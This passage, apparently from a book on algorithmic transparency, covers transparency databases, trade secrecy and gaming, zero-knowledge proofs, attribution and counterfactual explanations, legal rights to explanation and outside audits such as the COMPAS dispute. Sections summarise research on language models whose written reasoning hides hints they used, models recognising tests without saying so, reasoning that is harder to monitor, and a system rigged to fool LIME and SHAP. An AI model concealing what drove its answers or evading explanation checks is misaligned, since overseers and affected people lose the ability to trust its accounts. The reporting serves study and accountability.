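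The European Union has a much more detailed register. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a reason when they remove or restrict a post, and send a standardised statement of that reason to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, and concluded that the standard form did not fully suit what platforms had to report.

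Researchers can use the database to compare how often platforms remove posts, on what stated grounds, and whether they report using automation. It contains hundreds of millions of entries, but these do not include the posts themselves, so nobody can tell from an entry whether a platform was right to classify a post as hate speech. To check, researchers need other data from the platforms.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team led by Stanford University researchers, scores companies that build large general-purpose models. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as details of its training data or how its model is used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not strictly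 comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney were joint last with 14. xAI scored this low even though it now publishes X's ranking code, which shows that a company can be open about one product but not another. A high score means only that a company disclosed the information, not that its model is safe or its training data lawful.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies and agencies usually defend secrecy by arguing that rivals would copy a published system or that people would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) say in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that New York City's education department uses both arguments to withhold details of how it assigns pupils to schools. The two law professors accept that both dangers exist but think institutions exaggerate them.

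The argument for trade secrecy is that a company will not spend money on a better system if competitors can copy it for free. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this does not apply when a public agency builds its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for it. The argument is also weak when an agency orders a custom system, since the contract can cover development costs. It is more persuasive for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers.

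Even then, they argue, secrecy can last too long. A competitor can normally buy a new machine and take it apart, so the secret of how it works is temporary. But a loan score's results are scattered among thousands of applicants, and only the bank knows who later repaid. A competitor may never work out the formula, even if it cost the bank very little to develop. Secrecy may also reward bad products, because the public cannot judge a scoring system it knows nothing about.

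As for gaming, Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes it a serious problem only under four conditions:

1. The system measures something that is only loosely connected with what the institution wants to know.
2. The disclosed information concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change improves a person's result without making the person more deserving of it.

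The invented bank runs little risk by telling applicants that its model counts a past bankruptcy against them, because they cannot change that history. Paying off debts fails the fourth condition, because it makes the applicant a safer borrower. Lying about years at one address meets all four conditions if the bank does not check.

Posts that fish for replies on X also meet all four conditions. X wants to identify posts that people value, a reply is weak evidence of this, and anyone can write "Agree or disagree?" under a photograph. In late 2026, X developed labels for such posts and a rule that ignores their replies, and published both. An institution can therefore defend against gaming by using a better measure instead of secrecy, though it may have to keep improving the measure. Cofone and Strandburg also cite research by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, who found that publishing an algorithm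 can make its predictions more accurate even when gaming takes little effort.

Some secrecy will still be reasonable. If a tax office announced exactly which returns it would audit, tax cheats could avoid detection more easily. The office could, however, show its criteria for choosing returns to an independent auditor.

### Publishing errors before rules

Cofone and Strandburg do not want institutions to decide for themselves whether their claims of secrecy are reasonable. They borrow the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal, such as a house owner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, to act on their behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. They treat public agencies, and some private companies that make important decisions about people, as agents of the public. Such an agent may want secrecy to protect an innovation or to hide poor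 work.

They propose starting with information that helps to tell these apart and is harmless to publish. Suppose the bank refuses 8 per cent of reliable applicants who have lived in the city for years, and 24 per cent of equally reliable newcomers. The gap is a sign that something may be wrong, but a competitor cannot rebuild the model from these two numbers, and an applicant cannot use them to cheat.

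Under the proposal, a large difference of this kind creates a presumption that the bank must disclose more. So does a strong imbalance between types of error, for example if the bank almost never lends to someone who defaults but turns away many people who would have repaid. The bank can rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. If it can't, a regulator or court can require further disclosure to suitable audiences. The public might get a description of the training data, while applicants might get a list of the factors that count. A regulator might get the exact weights, which competitors need not see.

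This is more practical than a general demand for openness, and it gives institutions a reason to reduce their errors. But it only works if they know what their errors are. The bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure wrongful refusals properly, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it considers too risky. Otherwise it would have to rely on estimates. Rotterdam had a similar problem, since it could confirm fraud only among people it investigated. The bank would also need to record which applicants are newcomers, and somebody would have to check its figures, as the inconsistencies in the European database suggest.

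### Proving that a rule was followed without publishing it

Applicants may also want assurance that the bank applied the same rule to them as to everyone else. Joshua Kroll and colleagues explained in a 2017 article, "Accountable Algorithms", how an institution can prove this while keeping the rule secret. The institution first makes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody else can see and the institution cannot later change. It then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

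A simplified version for the invented loan model would work as follows:

1. The bank converts its four weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by 1,000 and measuring debts as a percentage of income. They become −3,000, 900, 25 and −100. For each weight w, the bank chooses a secret random number r and publishes C = gʷhʳ. Here g and h are public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number. Nobody can work out w from C, because any weight could produce the same C with a suitable r. But the bank cannot feasibly find a second pair of numbers that fits, so it is committed to its weights.
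2. An applicant has one missed payment, debts worth 40 per cent of income and three years at the same address. The applicant takes the four published numbers and calculates C₀ × C₁¹ × C₂⁴⁰ × C₃³. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is a commitment to −3,000 + 900 + 1,000 − 300 = −1,400. This is the applicant's score, though the applicant still cannot see it.
3. The bank could now reveal the score, but four applicants with different records could then pool their scores and solve for the four weights. So it proves only that the score is too high for a loan. The limit of 15 per cent corresponds to a score of about −1,734, which is 334 lower. The bank commits separately to each binary digit of 334. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference between the score and the limit. It could not do this if the difference were negative.
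4. For each of these proofs, the bank first commits to some new random numbers. It then receives an unpredictable challenge and has to send back an answer that combines the challenge, the random numbers and its secret. A bank that was lying would almost certainly be unable to answer. The random numbers disguise the secret, so the applicant learns nothing except that the statement is true.

If every applicant checks against the same published commitments, the bank cannot secretly use harsher weights for some of them. The same approach works for more complicated programs, although proofs for large models take far more computing than the predictions themselves. In principle, X could use it to prove that it runs the ranking code it publishes. For a lottery, an institution can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a public number drawn later, so that no one can choose the winners.

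Such a proof does not show that the rule is good. The bank could commit to weights that treat newcomers unfairly and then correctly prove that it applied them to everybody. The proof also does not show that the data are true. If the applicant's record contains a stranger's missed payment, the result will be wrong even though the calculation is valid. And if an employee can overrule the score, the proof does not cover the final decision.

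Proof that officials ran the program they committed to does not reveal mistakes in the program itself. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because, through a programming error, about 90 per cent of the winners had come from the first two days of a month-long entry period. To rule out such an error, officials would have needed to prove that every entrant had an equal chance, and someone would have had to specify that requirement before the draw.

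## What explanations of a single decision reveal

A refused applicant can use the bank's proof to check that the bank followed its own rule and still not know why it refused. Engineers have four main ways to explain a single result. They can assign each input a share of the result, look for a change that would have reversed it, have a language model write out its reasoning, or trace the calculation inside the network.

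### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its share in a result. A popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The share of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

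The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. This amounts to revealing the applicant's details one at a time, noting how much the score changes when detail i is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose a bank gives everyone 5 risk points, adds 10 for a missed payment and 20 for heavy debts, and adds a further 30 for having both. It refuses anyone above 35. An applicant with both problems scores 65. If a detail that has not yet been revealed counts as no problem, there are two orders to average:

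| Order | Added by the missed payment | Added by the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 (from 5 to 15) | 50 (from 15 to 65) |
| Debts first | 40 (from 25 to 65) | 20 (from 5 to 25) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

The two shares add up to 60, the whole difference in score between this applicant and one with no problems. The formula splits the extra 30 points equally between the two problems. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 25, which is low enough for a loan. But an applicant who subtracted the missed payment's 25-point share from 65 would expect to score 40 and be refused again.

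SHAP usually fills in missing details from other people's records, so the shares also depend on whose records it uses. Suppose that 90 per cent of the bank's customers have heavy debts, 10 per cent have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 26.7, and the same calculation gives the missed payment about 35 points and the debts about 4. The order of importance has reversed, although the applicant and the model have not changed. The debts now count for less because most of the bank's customers have them too.

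Two inputs give only four sets to check, but Rotterdam's model, with 315 inputs, would give about 7 × 10⁹⁴. Software therefore has to take samples or use shortcuts that exist for some kinds of model.

Other methods give different answers. LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many small random changes to a case, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in one input. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four real-world datasets and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Data scientists who faced such conflicts tended to settle them by rules of thumb.

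An institution can also rig an explanation. LIME and SHAP feed the model invented variants of a case, which often look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a system that checked whether each record looked real. It classified people by race alone when the record looked real, and used an irrelevant input when it looked invented. On the COMPAS criminal records, the explanations could present the irrelevant input as the important one, while race decided the real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP to make the trick harder. A regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination should therefore not rely on explanations from software that the bank could have designed its model to fool.

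### What attribution cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on a class of explanation methods that affect even an honest institution. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would have had alone.

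Suppose a model predicts default risk from one input, the number of years a person has lived at their address. It gives a risk of 20 per cent for someone with no years there and 14 per cent for an applicant with five. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole difference, −6 points, to the five years. Beyond five years, the model's predicted risk may go on falling, or it may already be rising from a low point at four years. The applicant gets −6 in both cases, so cannot tell whether staying longer would help.

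Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test with two error rates. A user who wants to know whether raising an input raises the output can miss the effect in a model that has it or infer it in a model that doesn't. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would make each error half the time. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better combination of error rates than guessing.

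This guarantee covers the worst case, so a particular model may behave much better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory and on eight standard datasets. Attributions remain reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. For other questions, the researchers recommend running the model many times on altered inputs, as the reporters in Rotterdam did.

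*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed for the same functions. In the two-input scorecard, a grouped attribution could list 10 points for the missed payment, 20 for the debts and 30 for the combination, which is how the bank calculated the score.

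*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof is very short, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Suppose the two inputs are a person's income and the tax they pay. One good model then relies mainly on income and another, equally good, mainly on tax. A faithful ranking puts the model's main input first, a stable one gives the same order for both models, and a complete one, in a different sense from Bilodeau's, has to put one of the two inputs above the other. Completeness is probably the least harmful property to give up, since the bank could report that the two inputs are tied. How unevenly the credit is split depends on the kind of model. Lasso, a method that drops redundant inputs, can give all the credit to one of the two, while in a random forest,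 which averages many decision trees, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

### What would have changed the answer

Attributions are a poor guide to what an applicant should do, so the bank could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the applicant's details that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended such explanations in 2017, partly because an institution can give them without revealing its model.

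In the invented loan model with four weights, suppose an applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,780, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for three years. The model predicts a risk of 15.9 per cent, slightly above the limit of 15. The bank can truthfully write, "With £3,000 more income you would have been accepted." Any other line in this table would be just as true.

| Change | Predicted risk |
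|---|---|
| £3,000 more income | just under 15% |
| £800 less debt | just under 15% |
| One more year at the address | 14.6% |
| No missed payment | 7.1% |

Which counterfactual the bank sends matters a good deal. Most people would find it easier to pay off £800 than to raise their income by £3,000. Only the last line would prompt an applicant to notice that the missed payment belongs to a stranger. A bank that doesn't want to discuss how it treats newcomers can leave out the line about the address. One remedy is to send several counterfactuals, starting with the changes that are easiest for the applicant.

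The figures in the table also hold only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays £3,000 more, the years at the current address drop to zero and the predicted risk rises to 19.2 per cent.

Updating a model can also make an explanation out of date. Suppose the applicant pays off £800 and applies again a month later, but the bank has since retrained its model after a rise in defaults, moving the constant from −3 to −2.9. The risk is now 16.3 per cent, and the bank refuses again. Even without an update, a different but equally accurate model might still have refused the applicant after the £800 repayment.

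In 2021 Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed looking for changes that would still be enough if the weights moved within a chosen range. To be safe against a constant of −2.9, this applicant would have to pay off £2,000. This advice is more reliable, but if the bank never updates the model, the applicant will have paid off £1,200 more than necessary. A bank could instead promise to honour its letter for six months, so that it bears the cost of an update it chose to make.

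### A language model's own account

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. This text, called a chain of thought, is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Nothing about how a model produces text guarantees this, even though a chain of thought looks like the most natural explanation of an answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that study and repeated it with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download or run. Young's procedure was as follows:

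1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models came to use the hints more but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

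Young's models did better on average. They switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a strict judge, itself a language model, found an acknowledgement in 70 per cent of those it assessed. The best model reached 90 per cent and the worst 40, with little relation to size. A looser method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The results varied with the hint and with the method:

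| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Tags in the question mark this answer as correct | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79% | 88% |

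The figures in the professor row depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model may mention the professor and then present its answer as its own independent work. The looser method accepts that mention, whereas the strict judge required the reasoning to depend on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible changes to the model between the two studies. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

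Users often see only the final answer, which tends to leave out the hint. A company that hides the reasoning from customers therefore withholds the more informative part. In a rough word search, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign is that a model answers yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, giving a different plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

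Training can make the problem worse or better. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gave a model arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. Following the hints raised its score, and the reward did not require it to disclose that it had used them. Four changes to the training all made the model mention the hints substantially more often.

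Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that a model's reasoning text can reveal that the model is about to misbehave, even if the text doesn't exactly match the internal calculation. But an applicant who wants the real grounds for a refusal needs an account that includes the decisive fact, because without it the applicant has nothing to dispute.

### Tracing the calculation inside the network

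Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of relying on its own account. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to find out whether the model reached the answer, Austin, by first working out "Texas" or by simply associating Dallas with Austin.

1. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It consists of millions of features, here meaning internal units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
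2. They recorded which features were active on this sentence and how strongly each influenced the others. Where the substitute's results differed from the original's, they added correction terms.
3. They removed weak connections and grouped the remaining features by hand. One path led from Dallas to Texas, another from the word "capital" to features that prepare the model to name a capital, and the two joined at Austin.
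4. They returned to the original model and replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California. The model now wrote "Sacramento".

The strongest evidence is that changing the state made the model answer with the capital of California, which should not have happened if it had only associated Dallas with Austin. This showed that an intermediate step, which appeared nowhere in the text, helped determine the answer.

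In another trace, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum on one path and working out the last digit on another. When the researchers asked how it had found 95, it instead described the method schools teach, adding the units and carrying the 1.

These traces cover only part of the computation. The substitute network predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases, and the correction terms that make up the difference are unexplained. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues reported getting satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Understanding even a short prompt took hours of work, so no bank could do this for every refusal.

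A newer technique gives a less detailed account of a model's internal workings, but one that is easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of its internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its written output. Because the training rewards only reconstruction, a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

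Research priorities have moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues).

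One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that companies have had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, and want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. Such an investigation may justify weeks of expert work on one decision, unlike a routine explanation for a borrower.

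### Models that need no separate explanation

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, developers should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. Her main argument is that a separate explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches the model only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the person who receives it doesn't know whether theirs is one of them.

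Developers usually reply that a readable model would be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit or court records. The example is a set of rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

- Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
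- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose owner keeps its workings secret. Rudin suspects that simple models can often match black boxes, because when many different models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She therefore wants to put the burden of proof on the developer, and thinks no institution should use a black box for a serious decision if a readable model performs as well.

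Even a readable rule can be too much to take in. Zachary Lipton points out that a linear model with a great many inputs may be no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Burrell's spam filter is readable, but it has 1,899 weights and its behaviour still surprised people.

There is also experimental evidence that being able to read a model does not make people better at catching its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had thousands of participants estimate flat prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model with its weights predicted its output more accurately but were worse at noticing when it had made a large error, apparently because the numbers distracted them from the flat's unusual features. This suggests that officers should see the case before the weights, but it does little to weaken Rudin's argument that inspectors and applicants should be able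 to see the rule.

The reply about images and language is more serious, because nobody has a short rule that identifies a tumour from thousands of pixels or answers an arbitrary question. Rudin and others have built networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. *Sum-of-Parts* describes a related approach, in which a network is built so that its prediction is a sum of contributions from groups of inputs. These designs make the last step readable, but it can remain unclear how the network recognises a similar part or chooses a group.

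Rudin's case is therefore strong for loans, parole and welfare checks, where the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person, and weak for general-purpose language models. Even where it is strong, it has a limit, because an applicant can learn from the rearrest rules that being 19 and male counts against him, but not whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises what a company must provide under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

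The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The judges suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to recommending counterfactuals. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot pass a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

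The words "actually applied" make the ruling demanding. A plausible explanation generated afterwards would not satisfy it if the score was produced in another way. A list of SHAP values might be accurate and still not show the customer how the company had used the data.

The privacy rule applies to automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

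The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the classification rules and most technical duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it does not postpone Article 86. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation already applies. But a bank might argue that nobody can treat its system as high-risk until the classification rules take effect, and the courts may have to settle this.

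American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the official commentary lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and it suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

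The commentary also allows more than one method of choosing the reasons, and different methods can produce different main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. For example, an applicant to the invented bank has one missed payment and has lived at the same address for three years. If all applicants average 0.3 missed payments and five years, the missed payment raises this applicant's z by 0.63 relative to the average and the short stay raises it by 0.2, so the missed payment is the main reason. If those who only just passed average 0.9 missed payments and eight years, the missed payment adds 0.09 and the short stay adds 0.5, so length of residence becomes the main reason. A letter giving either reason would be accurate but would not tell the applicant what to do next.

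### Are people any easier to explain?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. People accept a loan officer's stated reasons for a refusal without asking what happened in the officer's brain, although psychologists have good grounds to doubt such reasons.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position. This is much the same failure that Chen and Young measured in language models. One of Young's six hints was moving the wrong answer to the first position, though it changed far fewer answers than the other hints did.

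The objection is a good reason not to ban a model merely because no one can explain it completely. If a hospital's scanner software finds more tumours than its doctors do, and the doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either, banning the software would lead to more deaths without making the decisions any clearer.

This argument is weaker against a duty to give reasons, because human decision-makers often have that duty too. Regulation B applies whether a lender uses a scoring formula or an officer's judgement, and judges in many countries have to publish their reasoning. Those reasons may be incomplete, but the person who gives them can be held to them. If a judge writes that a late filing was decisive, lawyers are likely to cite the ruling in the next case, and an appeal court can overturn it if the filing was on time. Nobody can be held to a model's chain of thought in this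 way unless an institution agrees to answer for it.

A model biased against applicants from one district affects more people than an officer with the same bias, because the model assesses every application and the officer sees only some of them.

The best answer to the objection is that some kinds of explanation are easier to get from a machine. Nobody can show an officer the same applicant twice, once with the missed payment and once without, and expect the officer to forget the first meeting. The bank can run its model on 10,000 variants of one application overnight, so it is reasonable to expect the bank to do this even though no officer could.

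## What outside tests and audits reveal

An outsider who can query the bank's system can test it with 10,000 variants of an application without seeing its weights. Researchers and journalists have used this and similar methods to study job advertisements, video recommendations and court software.

### Testing from the outside

Social scientists tested people this way before they tested software. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, giving each a name at random. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and 6.45 per cent of those with names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Because the names were random, better qualifications could not explain the gap.

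Pairs of inputs that differ in one trait work even better on software, because the first application does not affect how it treats the second, though with a language model the auditor has to repeat each pair many times. But a paired test detects only the effect of the trait the auditor changes. If the bank's form included nationality but the model did not use it, changing the nationality would make no difference. The model would still disadvantage recent immigrants through its weight on years at one address. To detect this, the auditor also has to change the address history, which means deciding which facts usually go with being a recent immigrant.

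Online platforms also respond to a person's past behaviour, so auditors create automated accounts that build up a history. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta described an experiment with simulated users who differed only in the sex listed in their Google ad settings. The simulated users all visited job sites, and the researchers then recorded which ads appeared when they visited a news site. An ad for a coaching service that promoted jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. Such accounts allow controlled comparisons, but they lack the friends and years of browsing history that real people have, and platforms can block the ones they detect.

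Users can supply the missing history by donating records of what a platform showed them. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited about 22,700 YouTube users to install a browser extension for a 2022 study. Compared with a control group whose clicks YouTube never received, pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented about 43 per cent. However, the participants were volunteers, who may have been unusually annoyed with their recommendations.

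Auditors can also compare a system's past predictions with what happened later. They don't need to invent inputs, but they have to rely on whoever recorded the outcomes. The best-known audit of this kind started a dispute in which both sides' calculations were correct.

### The arithmetic of the COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of the COMPAS risk tool. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were charged with new crimes within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

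| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). The vendor, Northpointe, looked instead at defendants with medium or high scores. Of these, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended, so a medium or high score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Northpointe concluded that the tool was not biased.

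Both calculations use the same table, and four quantities connect them:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision, PPV, is the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend.
- The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

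FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in a 2017 article to explain the dispute. The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's guess.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50 per cent. The tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and, because its precision is 60 per cent, 200 of the 500 others, which is a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, the base rate is 20 per cent. The tool flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 80 of the 800 others, which is a false positive rate of 10 per cent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though the tool's precision and miss rate are the same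 in both groups.

A developer could bring both false positive rates to 25 per cent and leave the miss rates unchanged. A flag would then be right 71 per cent of the time in one group and 38 per cent in the other, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with many levels. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

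In Broward County the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS missed 28 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 48 per cent of the white ones. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found.

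A gap in false positive rates between groups doesn't settle which measure of fairness should count. A defendant who is kept in jail but would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false positives. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have objected that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ even when a tool treats everyone with the same risk alike. This is a good objection to treating the gap as proof of a discriminatory rule, but a weaker one to using it as a reason to demand more disclosure, as Cofone and Strandburg propose.

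Both sides also relied on police and court records. If the police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, then some of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than crime, and Northpointe's precision figures are no more reliable than ProPublica's false positive figures.

### How much a clean test proves

COMPAS made plenty of errors to count. It is harder to interpret a test that finds none. Suppose an auditor sends the bank 3,000 applications and the software never wrongly refuses one. If the true failure rate is p and the n tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

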